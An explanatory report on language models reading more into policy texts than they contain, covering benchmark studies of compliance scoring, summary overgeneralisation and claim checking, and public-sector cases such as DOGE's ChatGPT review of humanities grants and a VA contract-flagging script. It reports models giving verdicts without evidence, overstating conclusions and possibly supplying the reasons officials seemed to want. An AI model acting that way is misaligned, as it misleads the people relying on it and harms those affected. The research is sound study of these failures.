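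Xu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating 21st-Century Competencies in Postsecondary Curricula with Large Language Models*, studied a similar judgement in education, namely how far courses develop skills such as critical thinking and collaboration. They compared models' answers with 7,600 human scores covering 200 courses and 38 skills. No model matched human precision on the finer distinctions. Detailed descriptions of learning activities were the most informative documents, which makes sense because a brief catalogue entry may name a skill without describing how students practise it. Guiding the models' reasoning improved results modestly, partly by reducing bias in their inferences from teaching-related keywords.

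### Why are corporate statements hard to score?

Keywords are also a problem in corporate statements, which can mention every relevant topic without describing anything the company has done. Australia, Britain and Canada require certain companies to report how they address the risk of modern slavery in their supply chains. Companies have published more than 80,000 such statements worldwide, far more than experts can review. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Rules*, describe the statements as often vague and promotional, with compliance information mixed into corporate messaging. They tested models on sentences from a collection of 5,731 Australian statements, in which annotators had marked whether each sentence met particular reporting criteria.

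The criterion on remediation shows why tone is a poor guide. A company that has caused or contributed to modern slavery should describe what it did to put things right, and one that has found no cases may describe what it would do if it found one. The guidelines give an example that doesn't count, in which a company says it understands "the importance of workers knowing their rights" and of addressing violations "when necessary". The sentence contains no remedy, but a model that looks for relevant and positive language will credit it. A model makes the same error when it treats a company's intention to work with outside evaluators as a commitment.

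Some sentences look compliant to a reader who doesn't know the exact rule. In one case, a company wrote that the boards of the three entities covered by a joint statement had approved it. A small model the team had trained for this work accepted this as proper approval, but the annotators had marked it non-compliant. The model didn't consider the extra conditions that the rules set for joint statements. Many lay readers would probably have made the same mistake.

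Human annotators can be generous too. In an example the team presents as a success, the model and the annotators both accepted a sentence about company officers who investigate code of conduct violations and decide on "remedial and disciplinary action", including dismissal. Dismissing an employee doesn't compensate a victim, but the guidelines count sanctions as remediation, so the label is defensible. However, the model's explanation described the sentence as being about modern slavery cases, which the sentence doesn't mention. A model trained on such labels may learn to make the same inference when the context supports it less.

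The results confirm that the task is hard, but they don't show whether models are more often too generous or too strict. Xu, Arodi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine sentences that a model wrongly credits with those it wrongly rejects. GPT-4o averaged 0.617 across nine criteria when its prompt included three worked examples, and the team's much smaller trained model averaged 0.639. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 0.855 on whether the right body had approved a statement but only 0.422 on whether a company had described its risks. The trained model wrongly rejected some approvals because the software that split the statements into sentences had cut off words such as "approved by". Both GPT-4o and the trained model's base, Qwen2.5, are now several generations old.

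### Tests on real compliance files

*Governance-as-Code* (September 2026) comes closer to real compliance assessments. It compares an automated pipeline for the AI Act with manual audits by lawyers and engineers at two enterprise deployments, and reports that the pipeline reproduced the auditors' findings with far less labour. The pipeline's developers made the comparison themselves, and two deployments are too few to estimate a bias.

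In the same work, the pipeline found failures that the companies' existing documentation hadn't flagged. A model could therefore read such documentation correctly, score it as the experts would, and still give a good mark to a system that fails an audit. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes existing compliance checkers for the Act as under-examined and measures how much of the law they cover. Gaps in coverage could also make results look too favourable, because a tool can't mark anyone down for failing a requirement it doesn't check.

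Rulings by regulators and courts would be a firmer standard than a panel's scores, but rulings on high-risk systems, the kind *AIReg-Bench* covers, will take time. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main requirements for these systems, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

AI developers' safety frameworks would be easier to use as a test because they are real and public. Stelling and colleagues have already scored twelve of them, so researchers could give a model the same documents and criteria and calculate its signed bias and overrating rate. They would have to make sure that the model's training data didn't include the published scores. The frameworks also contain the vague conditions and omissions that *AIReg-Bench* mostly lacks, so the results would better show how a model handles deficient evidence.

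## Do models find more in policy texts than is there when they classify and summarise them?

When models summarise a text, they often draw broader conclusions than it supports. The best measurements come from summaries of scientific papers, where the effect was large for several widely used models. There is less evidence for policy texts. The team behind one of the largest classification projects has warned, without giving a rate, that its model finds content in documents that isn't there. The research institute RAND measured an error rate in a test of claim checking, but that rate includes other mistakes as well as overstatement.

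In all three tasks, a model may process hundreds of documents, and nobody reads most of its answers. An error that an expert would spot in a single compliance file can therefore go unnoticed and be counted in a chart of the results.

### Classifying a thousand documents

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and other documents about AI, most of them American. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) reports a pilot project by researchers from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative to find out which AI risks these documents cover. They compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's announcement doesn't give a figure for the model's agreement with the reviewers.

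According to the model's classifications, the most covered risks were "governance failure", security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. The least covered risks included the welfare of AI systems and risks from many AI systems interacting.

In a note in its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model's understanding of "governance failure" is "not correct enough" to support the conclusion that this risk is among the most covered. Elsewhere, it describes a more general bias, in which models report too much coverage when a document contains governance-related language. This bias probably explains the problem. A law that creates an oversight board is an example of governance, but it may not discuss the risk that governance will fail. Almost every document in AGORA contains language about oversight, so a model that confuses governance with governance failure will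 find this risk nearly everywhere.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters more for some risks than for others. Suppose a model finds every document that covers a risk but also wrongly credits a share *f* of the documents that don't. If the true share is *t*, then

reported share = t + f(1 − t).

With *f* at 10%, a risk that 10% of documents cover appears to have 19% coverage, and one that 60% cover appears to have 64%. The rare risk looks almost twice as common as it is, while the common one barely changes. Their order stays the same as long as *f* is the same for both. But if *f* were 50% for "governance failure" alone, a true share of 10% would become 55%, and a rare topic would look like a leading concern of lawmakers. (These numbers are invented, since the real error rates are unknown.)

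Six documents are too few to reveal such errors reliably, even though the reviewers rated each one on many risks. If one document in ten contained wording that misled the model, a random sample of six would include no such document about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that an April 2026 update extended the mapping to more than 1,000 documents. The team also replaced a five-point coverage scale with three levels (none, minimal and good) and changed the prompts to reduce overconfident scoring, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven. The warning about over-attribution still applies to the larger set, so these changes don't seem to have removed the bias. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the findings as indicative. It has evaluated the method's reliability and uses spot-checks to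 find misclassifications, but systematic validation is still under way.

### One rubric, six sets of scores

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a Harvard Kennedy School study from July (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), used part of the same archive to compare models with each other. The researchers wrote rubrics for five themes: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed the method with 91 selected policies and tested it on 883 American documents from AGORA. They had described the study two months earlier in a Tech Policy Press article, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026).

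The rubrics contain 31 weighted criteria. Testing requirements, for example, make up 25% of the safety score. Six models used the same prompt to score policies from 0 to 100 on each criterion. They were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, and the "thinking" versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Most of these models now have successors, which the study didn't cover.

The models generally agreed on a policy's main theme, but not on how strongly it featured or what else the policy covered. For the AI provisions of an American defence act, Gemini gave national security 71.3 points and DeepSeek gave it 38.75. An analyst looking for policies that scored above 50 on national security would find this one using Gemini's scores but not DeepSeek's. GPT-5.2 gave the act 46 points for safety and security, and DeepSeek gave it zero for antitrust and civil rights.

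The models differed less when the question was simpler. The Tech Policy Press article describes a Biden-era rule on which countries could buy the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all answered "national security" when asked what the rule was about. With the detailed rubric, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, but Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. Across the policies, Grok gave a single theme more than 80% of the total weight over a third of the time.

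Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models tend to miss a policy's secondary themes, which is the opposite of overinterpretation. But this conclusion depends on a comparison with other software, an embedding model, and not with a panel of experts. An embedding model represents passages as lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software split each policy into 200-word pieces, compared every piece with every criterion, and kept the closest match.

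This method measures whether a topic comes up, but as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge, it can't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or exempts it. It also rarely gives very high or very low scores. The defence act got 49 points for antitrust, which probably doesn't mean that it was half as concerned with competition as a policy could be. DeepSeek's zero may be closer to what a lawyer would say. Even for the 20 policies that the team had selected as examples of safety policy, the embedding model's average score was slightly higher for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3).

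The study is therefore good evidence that changing the model changes the analysis, but it can't show which models read too much into a policy and which read too little. The article reports that the pattern held in both datasets, but the July paper's breakdown of the 883 documents in the larger archive includes only two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Their results were broadly similar to the embedding model's for three of the five themes. The main disagreement was over which documents were chiefly about safety and which about national security.

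### How many themes are there in 63 UN documents?

When a model has no list of categories to work from, the number it finds depends on the set-up. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at the University of Cambridge compared four ways of finding themes in 63 UN documents on AI. In the first, five experts read the documents themselves. In the second, a statistical model looked for words that often appear together and produced 14 rough topics, without quotations to support them. In the third, an analyst working with a custom version of GPT-4 got 713 codes (short labels for passages) and grouped them into 12 themes. In the fourth, a script sent each document to a GPT model separately and returned 473 codes and 57 themes.

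The 57 themes overlapped heavily because the script analysed each document separately, without access to the themes it had already labelled in others. Two more rounds of merging, using criteria that the researchers wrote, reduced them to nine. Someone who skipped the merging could report that the UN's work on AI covers 57 themes, when all four methods found the same core areas, including human rights, ethics, security and international cooperation.

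The experts also noticed assumptions and relationships that the texts left implicit, while the models missed important context. GPT-4 sometimes produced spurious results and followed its instructions inconsistently, so the researchers had to check its output throughout. They don't report how often these problems occurred. The written instructions required a quotation for every code, which makes the coding easier to check. The model dates from 2024, and some of its problems, such as limits on document length, probably matter less now.

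A model can make this kind of error and still score well. In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) discuss two cases from their own work, one on coding policy texts and one on summarising them. They warn that an output can look plausible or score well and still diverge from the reasoning the task requires. They also found that human evaluators may disagree with each other.

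### Checking claims against policy reports

A RAND test published in April 2026 comes closer to measuring overinterpretation directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems claims about research reports and asked how well each report supported them. The systems chose the correct answer from six categories 48% to 54% of the time.

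RAND's own summary mentions unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. The full list below comes from Pascal's *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a newsletter's digest of the report. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote the digest, so its details are less certain than RAND's. The examples are invented and are based on an imaginary report that found 40% of surveyed schools had an AI policy in 2025, up from 30% in 2024, and quoted two officials who disagreed about whether the policies helped.

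| Category | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Explicitly true | 40% of the surveyed schools had an AI policy in 2025. |
| True by inference | Most of the surveyed schools had no AI policy in 2025. |
| Partly true | The share with a policy rose in 2025 because of new state funding. |
| Divergent positions | The policies helped. |
| Contradicted | The share with a policy fell in 2025. |
| Unsupported | Schools with a policy got better exam results. |

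These categories fit the problem well. "Divergent positions" covers conflicting evidence, and "unsupported" covers missing evidence. "Partly true" covers claims that go beyond the source in one respect, which neither "true" nor "false" would describe well.

According to the digest, RAND tested three systems on a benchmark of 240 claims from 14 reports. The system using ordinary retrieval scored 48%. GraphRAG, which also maps how the people, places and ideas in the documents are connected, scored 54%. The system that received long documents in its prompt scored 53%. With 240 claims, the six-point difference between the lowest and highest scores could be due to chance.

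Accuracy rose to between 75% and 80% when the categories were reduced to true and false. So on roughly a fifth to a third of the claims, a system got true or false right but chose the wrong finer category. These errors are serious for a policy analyst, because the difference between "true" and "partly true" may be a missing condition or an unproven cause.

One of the errors was a clear overinterpretation. The claim was that several measures of teachers' stress had all risen by a statistically significant amount, but the report didn't describe the rise in one of them, difficulty coping, as significant. The expert therefore labelled the claim partly true, but GraphRAG labelled it true.

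Nobody can tell how typical this error was without a count of which categories the systems confused. Some wrong answers may have been too strict, for example by calling a reasonable inference unsupported. The experts' labels are also uncertain, because RAND relied on individual ratings and didn't measure how often experts agreed. Abdurahaman and colleagues describe the systems as baseline configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do at the end of 2026.

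Models also struggle with fine distinctions in ordinary fact-checking. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which 15 models tried to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly, even with reasoning and web search, but improved when given carefully selected evidence. RAND's systems had the relevant reports and still got about half the categories wrong, which suggests that finding the evidence is only part of the difficulty.

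### How summaries broaden conclusions

The most detailed evidence on summaries comes from a study of scientific papers, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways a summary can make a result sound more general than the original did.

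The most common overgeneralisation was dropping the words that limit a result to a particular group. This leaves a "generic" statement, such as "children like sweets", which could refer to some, most or all children. One abstract reported that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

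Summaries also changed the past tense to the present, which turned results about a study's participants into general claims. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat each day. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats.

The remaining change turns a finding into a recommendation. A paper on the design of government letters and other messages claimed "immediate implications for government communicators". In its summary, Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider more formal designs. This change would worry a policy analyst most, but it was rare, affecting at most 5% of summaries in the detailed results for the four older models.

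Two experts coded the texts, and a third person, who didn't know which summaries came from models, independently coded 100 of them. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion when the abstract did not. Peters and Chin-Yee collected these summaries in March 2025, using up to three prompts per model.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
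|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

These figures slightly understate the problem. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so a model could add one to only the other 80. With the simple request, LLaMA 3.3 did so for 71 of those 80, or 89%. No model in the table narrowed the conclusions of more than seven abstracts under any prompt.

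The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and the difference between their summaries and the abstracts was too small to rule out chance. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the trend isn't steady. On the medical abstracts, the number of texts with broad conclusions rose by 30 per 100 with GPT-4 Turbo, 45 with ChatGPT-4o and 21 with ChatGPT-4.5. The team used some models through chat websites and others through a programming interface, which may have affected the comparison. All ten models are now well out of date.

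### Comparing the models with human summarisers

Scientists and journalists exaggerate findings too, so a fair test has to compare models with people. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of medical research, written by experts for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee compared its summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of containing them were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the human ones. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this isn't the same as being five times as frequent.) The odds were about twice as high as for the human summaries for GPT-4 Turbo used through the programming interface, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and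 29 times as high for DeepSeek, though the last two estimates are very imprecise.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that specialists wrote for doctors, which is a demanding comparison. They point out that the models might compare better with summaries from a university press office, which has more reason to exaggerate. They also didn't ask the models to write as experts.

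A conclusion broader than the source's isn't always wrong. If a drug worked in a large, representative trial, describing its effect in the present tense may be justified, and may be more useful to a reader deciding what to do now. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. They compared the summaries with the original text, which is reasonable when the user has asked for a summary of that text. Their rates therefore count changes in scope, some of them harmless, and don't measure the share of summaries that would mislead someone.

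### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt, which included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple request. The number of broadened summaries rose from 29 to 67 for DeepSeek and from 48 to 61 for ChatGPT-4o and barely changed for LLaMA 3.3, but it fell from 14 to 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to work step by step made no clear difference overall.

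A prompt that asks for accuracy doesn't specify which changes count as inaccurate. A model could get every name and number right and still write "is effective" instead of "was effective in this trial". Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a more specific instruction, requiring the past tense, but they didn't test it. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, though many chat products don't let users change this setting.

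*Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up with newer models, suggests that the tendency may not have gone away. Models rated scientific conclusions and generics higher than both lay people and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting scientific results, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. The researchers raise the possibility that models overuse generics in summaries because they overestimate how credible generics are. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by referring to related research, so some of its high ratings may have been appropriate. The study measured judgements of sentences, and a model that rates generics highly won't necessarily add them to a summary.

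### From "may" to "must"

The meaning of a policy text depends heavily on verbs such as "may", "should" and "must". For example, saying that a regulator "may" inspect a company gives it a power, while "must" imposes a duty. A summary that swaps one for the other misstates the law, even if the rest is correct.

There is some indirect evidence that people use fewer cautious words when they write with AI. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "show" and "prove" hardly changed. The researchers consider this consistent with AI-assisted writing removing caution. But they compared different papers from different years, so changing fashions in the field could also explain the fall.

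Counting hedging words isn't enough to detect overstatement, because Peters and Chin-Yee found that the broadened claims often still contained "suggests" or "may". In one example, LLaMA 3.3 wrote that a study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing symptomatic blood clots after hip or knee replacement. The abstract had reported only on osteoarthritis patients and on clots within 90 days, and the summary omitted both limits despite its cautious verb.

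Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, lists changing "might" or "could" to "must" or "will" as a form of overstatement. Models can also exaggerate users' rights or leave out exceptions. As with adjudicative overreach in court summaries, readers end up attributing more to a document than it contains. Dewri also warns that models may fail to distinguish a company's general assurances from its actual practices.

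As an illustration, Dewri asked GPT-4o questions about the privacy policy of the IEEE, an engineers' association. The policy lets users edit their personal data and unsubscribe from messages, but it doesn't mention opting out of data collection altogether. Asked "Can I opt out of data collection?", GPT-4o answered yes, by unsubscribing. It substituted a related right that was in the policy for one that wasn't. A user who relied on the answer might unsubscribe from a newsletter and believe that the IEEE had stopped collecting their data.

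Dewri also asked whether the IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under the EU's data protection law. GPT-4o again began with yes, because the policy promises compliance with the law. It then wrote more cautiously that users "may have certain rights", but didn't mention that the right to erasure has exceptions, for example when an organisation needs the data for a legal claim. When the question included the sentence "Provide a comprehensive answer", the model added a paragraph on the exceptions, so it evidently could produce the missing information when prompted.

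Dewri chose these examples to show kinds of error, so they don't indicate how often each kind occurred in GPT-4o's output. The model is also now several generations old. Neither Dewri nor Peters and Chin-Yee counted how often "may" or "should" became "must". Such a count would be fairly easy, because the verb in a clause is simple to identify and a lawyer can judge whether a summary has changed its force.

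## What has happened when public bodies relied on AI readings of incomplete records?

Public bodies have used language models' judgements of incomplete records when cancelling research grants, identifying hospital contracts to cut and removing books from school libraries. In each case the model received much less text than a careful reader would have wanted, and in one case it received only titles. Court filings, official reviews and news investigations show how some of the errors arose, but often don't establish whether the model, the prompt or the missing text was at fault.

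### Humanities grants judged from short descriptions

The best-documented case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. In March 2025, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, began looking for NEH grants to cancel. Executive orders had targeted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to it. One of the two DOGE members, Justin Fox, then used ChatGPT to review grants that staff had marked "N/A", according to a May 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

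ChatGPT received the short project descriptions from a spreadsheet, not the grant applications. The prompt included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and an instruction to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No". Fox didn't define DEI and testified to having no idea how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

The model answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that it would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. Its explanation for the plastics history summarised the project and added "#DEI" at the end.

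ChatGPT's yes for the Uyghur study is a defensible answer to the question as worded, because "relate at all" is such a low bar. Fox overinterpreted that answer by treating a loose connection as a reason to end a grant. The plastics answer is harder to defend. The description made clear that the project was about industry and local regulation, so missing text doesn't explain the error. It may have come from the undefined term or from the model. Judge Colleen McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that the DOGE team wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them, which is plausible, but nobody tested it in court.

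Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and gave the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. McDonald noticed that some of them made no sense. In an email on 1 April, he argued that a grant should continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, rejected this, and Fox sent the termination notices under McDonald's name. The cancellation lists had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

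Because so few grants survived, it is hard to say how much ChatGPT's answers mattered. One witness from inside the NEH testified that the review started with DEI but widened to any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. A termination letter reproduced in the ruling doesn't mention DEI. Some of these grants would probably have ended whatever ChatGPT answered, in which case its answers served more to justify the terminations than to select which grants to end.

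The details came out because scholarly associations sued in May 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes a long dispute over documents, with the plaintiffs complaining that the government wouldn't search DOGE's records. The court ordered the government to comply in December 2025 and had to repeat the order in February 2026. McMahon eventually ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, but PBS quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

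### Veterans' contracts read from the first few pages

DOGE also used a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care, wrote a script to find contracts the department could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source, and published its investigation that June.

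The script gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's value. In a second, it labelled the contract as "munchable" (Lavingia's word for cancellable) or not, based mainly on whether the contract directly supported patient care. The prompt didn't define terms such as "core medical/benefits", and the model had to assess whether prices were reasonable without being given any prices to compare them with.

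The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and one of them is a clear example of a verdict reached despite missing evidence. According to ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts, the model entered "not found" in every field for this contract but still flagged it, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

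Cutting the text short may explain why the model had no information about the lifts, but not why it gave a verdict instead of reporting that it had no basis for one. The instruction to flag whatever didn't directly support patient care probably contributed, since a blank file contains no sign of patient care. Similarly, in the Colorado benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often answered "ineligible" when a required fact was absent. The instructions had also become more one-sided over time. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag.

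Other flags had different causes. The model judged that internet service for VA offices was too far removed from patient care, which was a reasonable reading of a bad instruction. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These extraction errors occurred because the script sometimes supplied an outdated version of the contract and the model sometimes picked the wrong figure from the page.

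Nobody outside the department knows how many cancellations resulted from the flags. Lavingia passed the list to VA employees and said that no contract ended without human review, and the department said its own experts carried out several rounds of checks. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but the flags may not have caused those cancellations. Some VA staff told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The total number of cancellations is also uncertain. The department put it at nearly 600, while Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655, as ProPublica later reported. Two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate, citing the AI tool among their reasons.

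### Library books judged by title

The school district in Mason City, Iowa, asked ChatGPT to judge library books without giving it any of their text. A 2023 state law required school library books to be "age-appropriate" and excluded any with descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act. The district thought it had no time to read its books before term started. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that the assistant superintendent instead entered the titles of almost 50 commonly banned books into ChatGPT and asked whether each contained a description of a sex act. ChatGPT answered yes for 19, and the district removed them.

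ChatGPT could draw only on its training data, which might have included the novel itself, reviews of it or complaints from parents who wanted it banned. Some of its answers were right on a literal reading of the law. *The Color Purple*, for example, does describe rape. But the district couldn't tell a correct recollection from a guess based on a book's reputation. The starting list made this worse, because much is written, accurately or not, about the sexual content of books that people often try to ban. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I. to Help Determine Which Books*, staff had already removed titles that were controversial for reasons other than sexual content.

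The superintendent, Pat Hamilton, checked the 19 titles against BookLooks, a website where parents review books for such content. That was better than no check, but weaker than reading the books. Pendharkar describes no similar check of the roughly 30 books for which ChatGPT answered no, so any mistakes in those answers would have gone unnoticed. When *Education Week* asked ChatGPT about the banned titles, some of the answers recommended consulting educators or reading reviews first. Under the district's existing procedure, a committee considers each challenged book, but Hamilton argued that the committee's view wouldn't have mattered if the law banned the book anyway.

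Local newspaper coverage in August 2023 brought the method to wider attention. One of the 19 books was *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's account of high-school football in Texas. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) interviewed Bissinger, and the district reversed that ban after the story appeared. ChatGPT's error could have come from the model's memory or from the breadth of "sex act", a term whose several readings the ambiguity-collapse paper also discusses. The published accounts don't establish which of these caused it, and they differ slightly on the prompt. Hagy (2023), in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*, quotes it as asking about a "description or depiction".

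### A child protection report that contradicted itself

The American cases mostly involve models that found too much of what officials were looking for. In the Australian state of Victoria, the error instead made a family look safer than it was. A child protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The state's information commissioner (OVIC) published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

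The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll as a strength of the parents, who had provided "age-appropriate toys", without addressing the conflict. Someone who read only the section on the parents' strengths would have been misled about the risk.

It is unclear what the worker typed into ChatGPT. Futurism reports that the worker admitted using it to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering client information. However, the commissioner's findings, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, describe personal and sensitive information being entered into the tool. Without the prompt, nobody can say whether the worker gave ChatGPT the fact about the doll, which it then failed to take into account, or only a mention of toys, which it turned into praise. The commissioner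 was confident only that the description didn't come from expert human analysis of the case.

According to an article in the same database, a representative in the case told the child protection office that they suspected ChatGPT had written parts of the report. The department reported the incident to the commissioner in December 2023. The commissioner found that the errors hadn't changed the court's or the department's decisions about the child.

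### Newer cases with thinner records

Three cases that became public between November 2025 and March 2026 look similar, but less is known about each.

In Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis saw body-camera footage of an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report. The agent supplied one brief sentence and several images, according to Fortune (2025). A full narrative based on so little would almost certainly contain details the agent hadn't given. Ellis found that official accounts of the agents' use of force differed from the footage, but she wrote only that ChatGPT "may explain" the inaccuracies, and officers can also write inaccurate reports without AI.

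Immigration and Customs Enforcement used an AI tool to sort job applicants in autumn 2025. Recruits with police experience took a four-week online course instead of the longer training for newcomers. Two unnamed officials told NBC News, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the tool had flagged anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including compliance officers and people who only hoped to become immigration officers. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports that some recruits were sent to field offices without proper training as a result. A single word in a résumé is very weak evidence of someone's career, but the tool may not have been a language model, since simple keyword software makes the same mistake.

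In February 2026 Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, because Adé's job duties supposedly didn't match the application. The duties in the refusal included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the *Toronto Star*. The letter disclosed the use of generative AI and said an officer had verified the generated content. The AI may have invented the duties, which would be closer to fabrication than to overinterpretation. But the department had cited a completely different occupation code from the one on the application (Moving2Canada, 2026), so a mix-up of codes or files is also possible. An earlier IRCC briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, had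 ruled out using generative AI to support decisions on applications.

### Michigan's system had no language model

Michigan's unemployment agency made a comparable error a decade earlier with conventional software. From 2013 to 2015 its system, MiDAS, compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the system could determine that they had committed fraud, although many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings the software had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them.

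Michigan's software treated silence as proof of guilt, much as the VA's model treated a blank contract file as proof that a service was dispensable. But Michigan's designers wrote the inference into the software as a fixed rule, so anyone who read the rule could have predicted the result, and changing the rule would have stopped it. The VA's model generated the assumption itself and might have generated a different one for the next contract.

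### What can case reports establish?

Unlike benchmarks, case reports can prove that an error happened in real use and that people acted on it. They can also show why a safeguard failed. McDonald spotted bad rationales but had no power to stop the cancellations. In Canada, an officer approved job duties that had nothing to do with the applicant. Both cases had a "human in the loop", and a better model alone would not fix what went wrong.

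These cases are a poor guide to how often models overinterpret. They surfaced through a lawsuit, a leak, local reporters and a representative who became suspicious, and people don't sue over grants that ChatGPT classified correctly. Lawyers and journalists also pick the most absurd answers from each case. The cases are misleading about the direction of errors too. A researcher who loses a grant will complain, but few people would notice if a model had wrongly spared a wasteful contract, so errors like the one in Victoria are probably underreported.

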